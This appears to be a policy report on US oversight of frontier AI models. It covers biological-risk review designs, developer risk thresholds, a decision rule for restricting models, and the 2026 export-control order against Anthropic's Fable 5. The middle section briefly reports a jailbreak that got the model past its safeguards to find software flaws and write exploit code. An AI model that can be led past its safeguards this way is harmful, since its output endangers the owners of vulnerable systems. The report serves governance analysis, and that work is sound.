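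A proposal for cyber partners could be adapted to biology. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners based on the function they perform. For biology, those functions might include DNA screening, vaccine development and outbreak detection. Liu keeps to the order's cyber scope, although participants at the Federation's January meeting broadly agreed that AI is changing biological risk (Federation of American Scientists, 2026).

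### Three designs and who would run them

The smallest change would be to add a biological threshold to the existing designation, so that a model is covered if it crosses either that threshold or the cyber one. This is close to Bearman's proposal. Developers would have one process and one deadline. The director of the NSA would presumably still make the determination, but would depend on CAISSI or the Energy Department for biological results, because the NSA's expertise is in communications and computers.

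Adding a second trigger for biology would also require the president to amend Section 2 of the order, which directs officials to help operators such as rural hospitals get covered models where appropriate. That help makes sense for a model that finds software flaws, but not for one that officials have designated because it can provide dangerous information about biological viruses.

The trigger level would also be hard to choose. The best models already beat most virologists on written tests, so a threshold at expert level would cover nearly every new frontier model. A threshold based on laboratory trials would be more meaningful, but the results would arrive after the model's release. Two triggers also produce more false alarms than one. If each test wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, and the errors are independent, the two together will flag 19%. That rate may be acceptable if flagged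 models are reviewed, but not if they are banned.

A parallel biological track would avoid some of these problems by giving biology its own test, timetable and partners. CAISI is the obvious body to run it because it already covers biosecurity and has agreements with the main developers. Sherwood-Randall's summary of the Harvard report goes further, recommending mandatory biosecurity evaluations before release, with a body such as CAISI setting the standards.

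CAISSI would need help with the classified and practical parts of the work, and the Energy Department's laboratories are well placed to provide it. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory ran a wet-lab study in 2025 and found results "consistent with skills-based uplift", although only ten people took part. Health agencies know which pathogens have vaccines or treatments and would have to respond to an outbreak. But they are less suited to running the track, because they have little experience testing AI models and some fund research that a strict rule could slow.

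Outside evaluators could do some of the testing. Liu wants the Defense Department to appoint federally funded research centres as assessors of the cyber standards, because they do not depend on developers for money. Cleared federal agencies would keep the final decision. The centres she names have experience in AI and cybersecurity, so biological testing would need different ones. Lawrence Livermore has the same legal status and could be one of them. The Belfer Center analysis proposes licensed private auditors who would enforce biological safeguards to government standards. This would reduce CAISSI's workload, but the auditors would compete for the same few experts.

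Running cyber and biology reviews in parallel fails if no one coordinates them. Suppose the NSA finishes its cyber tests of a model on 1 March 2027, but CAISSI needs until 15 March to finish its biology tests. The developer could launch on 2 March without breaking any rule, and the biology result would arrive after the launch. The two bodies might also give contradictory advice. One official should therefore receive both results and give the developer a single answer by a fixed date.

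The broadest design is a general national-security test, which would cover any ability that could cause grave harm. The unpublished framework may already be moving in this direction, since it reportedly refers to "national security risks" and not only to hacking. Officials would not have to amend the order each time a new danger appeared. But no agency has expertise in every field, so a group such as TRAINS would have to coordinate the work. Without one agency in charge, reviewers could end up examining many risks superficially. Developers would also struggle to predict what might count against them, so this design is the most likely to become licensing in practice.

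Of the three, the parallel track seems the most workable. A cyber review can be useful just by giving defenders time, but a biological review needs to end in a decision about release. A separate track can be designed to produce that decision. CAISSI could not run such a track properly on its current budget of $10 million a year. In the meantime, officials could ask developers to let CAISSI and the Energy Department's laboratories test covered models for biological risk during the 30 days the order already allows. This would need the developers' agreement but no new order, and it would still miss any model that is dangerous only in biology.

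### The advisory council's review

The White House has begun to study biological risk but has not committed to any of these designs. At its first meeting, in October 2026, the Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a panel of outside experts. The report is to evaluate cybersecurity, biosecurity and "model control and accountability", according to the White House account relayed by NDTV. That account includes no deadline and no mention of extending the order's review to biology.

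No findings appear to have been published by early December. On 8 November the Associated Press reported that the White House had mentioned the commission in a statement about AI oversight but had not answered specific questions about CAISSI. The task force's 120-day review was still under way on 3 December, when Wasinger and Yang (2026), in *Trump’s Super Intelligence Force should build a last-resort defense*, urged the task force to prepare for AI systems that humans cannot control. If the council reports before the task force finishes around the start of February 2027, its advice could still influence the recommendations on standards for advanced models.

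## Setting the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk

A government also has to decide how much danger is too much, whichever dangers it tests for. It can draw the line at a test score, a capability described in words, or the risk that remains with a model's safeguards on. AI developers have used all three kinds of line in biology, and their experience shows which decisions each one can support.

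### Scores, capabilities and remaining risk

A score is the easiest line to apply. Anthropic considers a result on the Virology Capabilities Test notable if it reaches the experts' average of 22.1%. On two longer tasks, in which the model plans how to obtain a virus, the threshold is 0.80 out of 1. Mythos 5 scored 56% on the Virology Capabilities Test, and 0.77 and 0.91 on the longer tasks. Mythos Preview, an older and generally weaker model, had scored 0.81 on the first of these. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 gives shorter answers and often skips small steps that earn points, and does not think it is less capable. A regulator who used that one task to decide on release would have blocked Mythos Preview and approved Mythos 5.

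Scores are therefore better for choosing which models to examine closely than for deciding which to release, and most developers use them this way. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), xAI and the start-up Magic are unusual in relying heavily on numerical benchmarks.

A capability line describes what someone could do with the model. A model reaches Anthropic's lower biological threshold, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons that could do catastrophic damage. No single test can show that a model has reached this threshold, so evaluators have to weigh scores, expert red-teaming and trials together. But they can replace an outdated test without rewriting the rule. A capability line also helps a regulator decide which safeguards a model needs. If the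 danger comes from people with a science degree and few resources, the safeguards have to stop those people but not necessarily a foreign intelligence service.

Release decisions should depend on the risk that remains after safeguards, which can change even when the capability threshold stays the same. In May 2026, Anthropic described the remaining catastrophic risk from Opus 4.8's help with known weapons as "very low but not negligible". Two weeks later, it dropped the word "very" in its description of that risk for Mythos 5.

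Remaining risk is also the hardest of the three to measure, because someone has to estimate how many people will try to misuse the model, how often the safeguards will fail and how much damage would follow. Anthropic puts no number on "low". If a government wrote that word into a rule without defining it, each developer would in effect choose its own limit. The American order sets no such line.

### How developers define biological danger

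OpenAI and Anthropic each have a lower threshold for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new weapons. The table compares these with Google DeepMind's threshold. METR collected the OpenAI and Google definitions in December 2025. Anthropic's definitions come from its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), a voluntary policy on catastrophic risks.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | What they could do | Compared with |
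|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI "High" | Novices with a basic technical background | Create known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI "Critical" | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Develop a highly dangerous new threat or, if the model works alone, produce a regulated or new one | No date given |
| Anthropic CB-1 | People with basic technical training | Make and use weapons with catastrophic potential | No date given |
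| Anthropic CB-2 | A well-resourced team without a world-leading specialist | Develop and use a new weapon that could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more | The best AI models of 2023 |
| Google DeepMind uplift level 1 | Groups with low to medium resources | Cause additional harm on a severe scale | A world without generative AI |

The same label can mean different things at different companies. Microsoft's "High" includes meaningful help for an expert developing a new weapon, which is close to what OpenAI calls "Critical". A government that asked developers to report every "High" model would get inconsistent answers unless it supplied its own definition.

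In July 2025 OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks for its user. The company treated it as "High" in biology as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the model met the definition, and has continued to treat its leading models this way. Under its framework, OpenAI can release a "High" model only after safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. A "Critical" model needs safeguards even during development.

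Anthropic handles CB-1 similarly. It assumes that a strong new model has crossed the threshold unless it finds compelling evidence to the contrary. Biological tests are often inconclusive, and under a rule like Anthropic's, an inconclusive result leaves the safeguards on.

### Mythos 5 and the CB-2 threshold

Because of doubt, Anthropic assumed that Mythos 5 had crossed the lower threshold, but it did not make the same assumption about CB-2, the higher one. Its June 2026 system card for Mythos 5 placed the model "near the border" of CB-2 but not over it. Anthropic expected the model to speed up the work of well-resourced expert teams on new biological weapons and "materially increase their chances of success".

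The strongest evidence that the model had crossed CB-2 came from the exercise in which pairs designed beneficial experiments, in this case to protect crops against a hypothetical engineered fungus. Two of the three generalist pairs did better than all three pairs that included a plant disease specialist. Anthropic took this as a sign that Mythos 5 could replace specialist knowledge on at least some tasks. But with only six pairs, the specialists could have a real advantage that, by chance, didn't show up in the results.

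Experts who questioned Mythos 5 also called it the strongest model they had evaluated. Several said it had done work they would otherwise have taken to a specialist consultant.

On the other side, the evidence pointed to weaknesses in the model's originality and judgement. It rarely proposed an approach that reviewers thought was new. It carried out plans despite having noticed flaws in them, and reviewers repeatedly had to make it correct optimistic timetables. In another exercise, five teams of three used it to plan a catastrophic biological attack, and every plan had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test in a laboratory whether the model's biological designs would work.

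Anthropic's conclusion is defensible under the current wording of CB-2. To meet the threshold, a model must be able to substitute for a world-leading specialist at every stage from design to use, and a model with such poor judgement probably can't. But that wording was only two weeks old when Anthropic applied it to Mythos 5.

In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the CB-2 threshold covered models that could "significantly help threat actors", such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. On 26 May, Anthropic changed this to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic (2026) says in the policy's change log that the update "revises" the threshold, but in the Opus 4.8 system card it calls the change a clarification and says its earlier reasons for finding that models did not meet the threshold would still hold.

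Critics disagree. The blogger thezvi says in *Claude Opus 4.8* that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to cross and that the change weakens the policy. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card*, a LessWrong post, makes the same objection. "Strictly" slightly overstates the difference, because the old wording required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19, while the new wording includes damage comparable to it.

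But the critics are right about the part that mattered for Mythos 5. It is hard to see how a model could materially increase an expert team's chances of success without significantly helping the team. Under the old wording, Anthropic would probably have had to argue that the potential damage was not large enough. Its August 2026 risk report has the same tension. As The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes the report, the company's models may give the relevant attackers significant uplift and still do not meet the new threshold.

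The finding affected the release less than one might expect. Anthropic gave Fable 5, the public version of the model, new filters that send questions about advanced biology to a weaker model. It also began offering vetted scientists access to Mythos 5's biological abilities. Under its policy, Anthropic plans to take roughly the same steps for a model that does cross CB-2.

The finding made more difference to security. For models above CB-2, the policy recommends that developers make it unlikely for even well-resourced attackers to steal the weights. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated state making a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards. If Anthropic had found that the model crossed CB-2, its next risk report would have had to discuss whether its security met the recommended standard, but it would not have had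 to withhold the model.

In *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), thezvi expects developers to modify a threshold whenever a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. Governments will be tempted to do the same when a popular product is just over the threshold. They will sometimes have good reasons to reword it, but they could judge models under both the old and new wording for a year and publish both results. Anyone could then see whether a model had passed only because the wording changed.

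The question remains unsettled with newer models. On 1 September Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 also has CB-1 capabilities but falls short of CB-2, again "with some uncertainty". It treats Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities too.

*Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of the public evidence, agrees that the model probably does not cross CB-2. But it notes that the finding may depend on fewer than ten experts, including three for chemical weapons, and that Anthropic has not disclosed any independent check of its biological and chemical evidence. The reviewers also suspect that one automated test understated the model's ability, because the model was limited to a million tokens, worth about $50, while the humans it was compared with had up to three hours, which the reviewers valued at $150 to $250 an hour.

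### Absolute risk and added risk

The amount of risk a line allows can also rise without anyone rewording it, if regulators measure risk against what is already available. A model's absolute risk is all the harm people could be expected to do with it. Its added risk, which developers usually call marginal risk, is only the harm they could not do anyway with other models and the internet.

Uplift is measured against a baseline, and it matters whether that baseline moves. OpenAI's "High" threshold compares a model with the tools of 2021, and Anthropic's CB-2 threshold compares it with the AI models of 2023. Both baselines stay fixed when a competitor releases a more dangerous model. If a regulator instead compares each new model with the best one available that day, every release raises the baseline for the next.

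Suppose a regulator permits any model that increases the total risk by no more than 10%. After ten releases, the risk could reach 2.6 times its starting level, and after 20, 6.7 times. Every release would comply with the rule, but the regulator might never have accepted the final level if a developer had proposed it in one step.

Anthropic's policy has moved toward a standard based on added risk. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic promised in the policy's first version to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Since February 2026, it has no longer promised to keep the absolute risk of its models acceptable regardless of what competitors do. It reasons that if one careful company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace.

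Under the July version, Anthropic must still acknowledge when its models pose a significant absolute risk. If added risk is a major factor in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. These checks are useful, but both bodies are part of Anthropic's own governance.

A government considering a single model has a strong reason to look at added risk. If anyone can already download an equally dangerous model, blocking the new one inconveniences its users and protects almost nobody. But Anthropic's reason for abandoning an absolute limit applies less to a government, which can restrict all the developers under its jurisdiction at once. The only models it can't restrict are foreign ones and those that people have already downloaded.

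A government could therefore use added risk to decide what to do about a particular model, and absolute risk, measured from a fixed date, to judge when the overall level had risen too far. At that point, restricting the latest model may achieve little, and screening DNA orders or stockpiling medicines might work better.

### A rule for deciding under uncertainty

Officials will rarely know for certain whether a model is dangerous, but they can work out how likely danger must be to justify restricting it. Let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Let *D* be the harm from restricting a safe model, including delayed research and lost sales, and let *L* be the harm from releasing a dangerous one.

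The expected cost of releasing the model is *p* × *L*, and the expected cost of restricting it is (1 − *p*) × *D*. Restriction is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *D*

Rearranging this gives the rule:

*p* > *D* ÷ (*D* + *L*)

If a wrong release does 100 times as much harm as a needless restriction, the line is a 1 ÷ 101 chance, or about 1%, that the model is dangerous, so officials should restrict a model even if they are almost 99% sure that it is safe. The figures in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for a real testing regime.

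Suppose 5% of the models developers submit are dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and clears 80% of the safe ones. For 1,000 models, the results would be as follows.

| | Bad result | Good result |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models (50) | 45 | 5 |
| Safe models (950) | 190 | 760 |
| Probability that a model with this result is dangerous | 19% | 0.65% |

Failing the test raises the probability that a model is dangerous from 5% to 19%, and passing lowers it to 0.65%. With the limit for acceptable risk at about 1%, officials should restrict the models that fail and release those that pass. About four in five of the models that fail are safe, but restricting them all is worthwhile because releasing a dangerous model does much more harm than restricting a safe one.

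If the test catches only 50% of dangerous models, it misses 25 of the 50. A model that passes then still has a 25 in 785 (3.2%) chance of being dangerous, which is above the line, so a pass cannot clear it. With the other numbers unchanged, the test would have to catch about 85% of dangerous models before a pass was enough.

Real biological tests may fall well short of this. The 2025 wet-lab trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If a doubling counts as dangerous and the trial would wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, its negative result would lower a 5% probability that the model is dangerous to 3.4%.

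The decision also depends heavily on how much worse it is to release a model wrongly than to restrict one needlessly. The table uses the same 5% starting probability.

| Loss from a wrong release | Line | No test (5%) | Good result, weaker test (3.2%) | Good result, stronger test (0.65%) | Bad result, stronger test (19%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times *D* | 9.1% | Release | Release | Release | Restrict |
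| 100 times *D* | 1.0% | Restrict | Restrict | Release | Restrict |
| 1,000 times *D* | 0.1% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

In the middle row, officials restrict a model unless a test clears it. Under the American framework, a developer may instead release its model unless someone finds a reason and a legal power to stop it. With a 5% starting probability, that default makes sense only if a wrong release is less than 19 times as harmful as a needless restriction. The default is easier to defend for hacking, where companies can repair much of the damage, than for biological weapons.

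### What the rule leaves out

The rule includes only two choices, but officials can also restrict part of a model. Suppose limiting its advanced biology to vetted scientists costs a tenth as much as blocking the whole model and prevents 90% of the loss. With *L* at 100 times *D*, this partial restriction is the best choice for any probability between about 0.1% and 8%. A model that passed either test would get the partial restriction, and one that failed the stronger test would be blocked entirely. Anthropic's treatment of Fable 5 resembles the partial restriction.

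The rule also doesn't prevent the line from drifting upward when governments measure only added risk. *L* should include only the loss that a restriction would prevent. If other models already make 90% of the harm possible, *L* falls from 100 times *D* to 10 times *D*, and the line rises from 1% to 9%. The higher line may be right for the model in question, but it also makes the next dangerous model easier to approve.

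The rule also applies to one model at a time. If a government releases 12 models in a year and each has a 0.65% chance of being dangerous, the chance that at least one is dangerous is about 7.5%, assuming the chances are independent. Officials who want to limit the risk over a year need a stricter line for each model.

Finally, danger is a matter of degree, and some mistakes are easier to undo than others. Officials could reflect this by using a higher *L* for open models, which nobody can withdraw once they are released.

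### Who sets the line

The developer is badly placed to choose the line because it loses sales if a government restricts its model needlessly, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a biological attack. If a company counted only a tenth of *L* in the example above, its line would rise from 1% to 9%. Anthropic, itself a developer, thinks third parties should probably decide which developers have to argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

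In her article for the Federation of American Scientists, Liu objects that the American order lets the director of the NSA both set the cyber standard and apply it, so nobody else with the right expertise can catch a mistake. An agency in that position can also adjust the standard to get the result it wants for a particular model, much as Anthropic's critics suspect the company of doing.

The decision rule suggests leaving the estimate of *p*, a technical job, to evaluators. Deciding how many needless restrictions are worth accepting to prevent one wrong release is a political choice, and virologists and codebreakers have no special authority to make it. Ministers or legislators should set that ratio before they know which company's product it will affect. A different official could then apply it to each model.

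### A public line with secret tests

The government can publish the line between acceptable and unacceptable risk without publishing its test questions. De Mooy points to the export rules for encryption and computing hardware. For decades the US government has published the technical limits that determine whether a product needs control, while keeping its assessment methods classified.

For encryption, one of the limits is the length of the key, the secret number that unlocks a message. Each extra binary digit, or bit, doubles the number of keys a codebreaker may have to try. American rules have long set the limit at 56 bits for one common type of encryption. A company could check whether its product exceeded the limit without knowing anything about how the NSA breaks codes.

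The closest thing an AI model has to key length is the computing power used to train it, which a developer knows in advance. De Mooy considers this useful for selecting models but not for defining danger, because a developer can stay just under the limit, and later training can make a model more capable with little extra computing power. She suggests that officials publish a computing or capability screen and update it as the technology changes.

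For biology, the government could publicly define a model as too dangerous to release without safeguards if it at least doubles the rate at which people with a science degree complete a set of laboratory tasks, compared with the tools available in 2023. It could also publish the acceptable level of remaining risk and the ratio of *L* to *D*, but would keep the questions, the pathogens they concern and the detailed results secret. A developer could run its own trials against the public definition, though it could not predict the government's finding as exactly as an encryption company can count bits.

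A description of the capability doesn't reveal which tasks the evaluators will use, so a developer can't easily train its model to score just below the line. But outsiders can't judge how many dangerous models a secret test misses, and the weaker test in the example shows how much that number matters. The government should therefore let cleared outside experts estimate the tests' error rates and publish those estimates.

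Publishing the line would give hostile states some idea of which abilities worry the government. It would reveal little in biology, because OpenAI and Anthropic already publish their thresholds, and Anthropic also publishes its models' scores and main weaknesses. A precise threshold in cybersecurity could reveal more, such as what the NSA finds difficult. Officials could describe the cyber line more broadly and still tell developers what kind of ability would bring their models under review.

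## What the US government did with Fable 5, Mythos 5, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra

The US government first acted against frontier models on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The government had not published any threshold by then. Two weeks later it asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. In September, after officials had finished their unpublished framework, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra.

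### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was available to the public. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, the company's programme for defending computer systems.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring it to get a licence before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company failed to comply, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). In export law, a foreign national is broadly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. The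 order therefore applied to a Canadian on a work visa in Boston as well as one in Toronto, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees.

Americans could still legally use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. It had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented one of Anthropic's customers. Checking people as they logged in would not have been enough, because many businesses build a model into their own software, which may pass on a foreign employee's request automatically, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig explains in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone and left its older ones running.

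| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected partners |
| 12 June | Lutnick imposes the licence requirement, and Anthropic switches off both models |
| 26 June | Lutnick exempts certain trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both models |
| 1 July | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |

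The controls lasted 18 days, and the public had no access to Fable 5 for 19 days. Some accounts date the return of access to 30 June, but Anthropic's notice dates it to 1 July.

### Why the government acted

Lutnick gave no specific reason in his letter. The trigger was a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests heavily in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted the model to find several software flaws. In one case, it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes a 24-hour scramble that began when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly took the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

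David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, has given the fullest account of the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises. Sacks says the administration asked Anthropic to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and Anthropic refused. He considered the danger grave because the jailbreak could make a cyber weapon work. In his view, Anthropic put its consumer product ahead of safety, and the government used export controls as a last resort.

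Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to CAISI, according to S&P Global (2026). That seems inconsistent with Transformer's report that CAISI's tests had little influence on the decision.

Anthropic said the jailbreak was narrow and the flaws were minor. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. According to Spencer Fane, more than 80 cybersecurity executives signed an open letter calling the threat overstated.

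If Anthropic is right about the other models, the jailbreak gave attackers almost no added capability. But the comparison covers only the flaws in Amazon's report, so it does not show what the same technique might have achieved against harder targets. The evidence that the technique was narrow also comes mainly from Anthropic, which wanted its product back.

The two sides disagree less about whether Anthropic resisted. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. Resisting withdrawal is different from refusing to let officials examine the model. Anthropic says it worked with the US government and UK AISI to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, and Sacks's complaint, as Rozenshtein reports it, is about the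 fix, not officials' access to the model.

In an earlier dispute, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company a "supply chain risk". A federal court has since found that the Pentagon's measures were unlawful retaliation (*Anthropic v. DOW Summary Judgment Order*, 2026). The ruling does not cover the Commerce Department's order, but it makes it more reasonable to suspect that the order was also a punishment. Hegseth publicly celebrated the Commerce order, and the government reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on models with comparable abilities.

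The Brennan Center's *Trump’s Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) notes that allies of the administration deny any connection between the order and the feud with Anthropic. The timing supports them, since the order came soon after Amazon's report. Two weeks later, the government also asked OpenAI, with which it had no such feud, to hold back a model. A real security fear probably prompted the order. As long as the government keeps its technical evidence private, it is impossible to tell whether hostility to Anthropic made the response harsher.

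### The terms on which the controls ended

Lutnick relaxed the controls in two steps. On 26 June he exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. According to Bove, the partners were over 100 American companies and federal agencies. Axios reported the next day that Fable 5 was still offline because the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet approved its return, although other agencies had. Kessler later testified that the original order, by contrast, had not needed formal approval from other departments.

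Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a small AI system that checks requests and replies, to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the technique more than 99% of the time. When it blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Within days of Fable 5's return, some users were complaining that it had got worse, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

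According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the government's own testers thought well of the safeguards that had supposedly made the order necessary.

In his letter of 30 June, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had committed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity. In its own announcement, Anthropic went further, promising officials earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, with Anthropic engineers to help them. It also promised computing power for government testing and prompt warning of serious jailbreaks.

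Anthropic has also begun work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft has four criteria:

1. How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, including weaker models.
2. How many different kinds of attack it makes possible.
3. How much skill and effort an attacker needs to use it.
4. How easily someone could find or obtain the technique.

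By Anthropic's account, the Amazon jailbreak would score low on the first two. The government might have disagreed, but with a shared scale both sides could at least have seen where they differed.

Lutnick kept the right to bring the controls back "should circumstances change" or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. Spencer Fane points out that Lutnick's letter sets no criteria for doing so and gives Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The settlement ended the dispute over one jailbreak but did not establish what would happen if there were another.

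### How export-control law reaches a model

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology that has military uses, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and detailed regulations. Normally it publishes a list of controlled items. It can also privately notify a company, in an "is informed" letter, that particular exports need a licence. The letter takes effect at once, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. The department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to Just Security, a law and policy publication.

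Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers Lutnick cited. One lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other lets it impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

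Neither provision mentions access to an AI model. To apply them to Fable 5, the department had to treat the model as a controlled technology and a user's access to it as an export. The first step is easier because a model's weights are information that someone could copy and send abroad, and Rozenshtein considers them the clearest fit for export law. The second is harder because Fable 5's users only send requests to Anthropic's servers and get replies, without ever receiving the weights.

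The second step relies on deemed exports. If an American company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to the foreigner's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that using a model counts as a release, because under the department's 2016 rule, potential access to a technology is not enough. In three published opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department also said that using software remotely is not an export. The House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests its members thought the department lacked this power.

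One possible government reply is that access might eventually give away much of the technology, because a foreign company could send the model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a method known as distillation. The Harvard essay counters this with a comparison to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner that version as a deemed export.

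Rozenshtein suggests the other reply, that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for building an attack tool, could themselves be controlled technology. This is more plausible for a dangerous answer than for a recipe or a letter, but Lutnick's order covered the whole model, whatever a user asked.

The order also covered every foreign country, although the military-intelligence provision names only some. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the fear of foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but calls a worldwide requirement on that ground unprecedented. In *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, export lawyer Dilyn Loveless presents the case for the government, which is that export controls have always covered software and other intangible technology, and that a frontier model is the kind of dual-use capability they exist to govern.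 This is a good argument for controlling the weights, but a weaker one for controlling the output that ordinary users see.

### What a court could review

Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, challenged the order in a federal court in Washington on 23 June. It asked the judge to cancel it and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). Legion argued that no statute gave the department this power. It also invoked the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic or political importance.

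Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) records that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The court therefore never ruled, and the government could use the same power again without a precedent against it.

A judge would probably have had limited room to question the department's technical judgement. The Export Control Reform Act exempts actions taken under it from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law people normally use to challenge an agency's decision as arbitrary. But such limits rarely prevent all legal challenges. Under the separate statute behind the Pentagon's designation, for example, judges can still hear claims that an official acted entirely outside the law or violated the Constitution, according to an analysis in Lawfare. So a court could more easily decide whether Lutnick had the power to restrict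 access, or had used it to punish Anthropic's speech, than whether Fable 5 was dangerous.

The Pentagon case shows that constitutional claims can succeed. The court found that the government violated free speech and due process by punishing Anthropic without first giving it a chance to respond. But the ruling came months after the designation. A developer whose new model is offline may prefer accepting the government's terms to waiting, which may leave a court with nothing to decide.

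### GPT-5.6

On 26 June, the day Lutnick restored some partners' access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6. OpenAI had planned to release the model to everyone, but at the government's request it began with a limited preview. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the limited preview "bad news" in a post quoted by the Center for American Progress.

Accounts differ on how the first users were chosen. OpenAI said it had shared their participation with the government. RANE, a risk-analysis company, says the government vetted them, while PYMNTS says the administration approved them. OpenAI kept control of its launch if it only sent officials a list, but if officials could reject users, they were deciding which American businesses got a valuable product first.

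On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI released the model generally on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The government had delayed the release without sending OpenAI an order like the one it sent Anthropic. OpenAI could in principle have refused to wait, but its main competitor's best model was offline at the time, so it had a recent example of what might happen if it refused.

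OpenAI accepted the delay as a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process. It objected to making this government access the long-term default, arguing that it keeps the best tools from users, businesses, cyber defenders and partners abroad. According to Axios, both OpenAI and Anthropic disliked the case-by-case approach and were pressing the administration for a regular procedure. Anthropic had gone further on 12 June, saying the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a fair and transparent law.

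Saif Khan, a technology adviser in the Biden administration, told Politico that officials had dismissed the risks for so long that they couldn't hire the experts they needed in time. He called the resulting approval system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The delay could still have been useful if officials wanted time to examine the model or warn operators of important systems. But approval does not show whether officials found a problem that OpenAI then fixed, or found nothing.

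### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

On 1 September, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical", the highest cyber level in its own framework, and it began releasing the model two days later. The government's voluntary framework had been complete for a month by then, so Astra should have been a good test of it.

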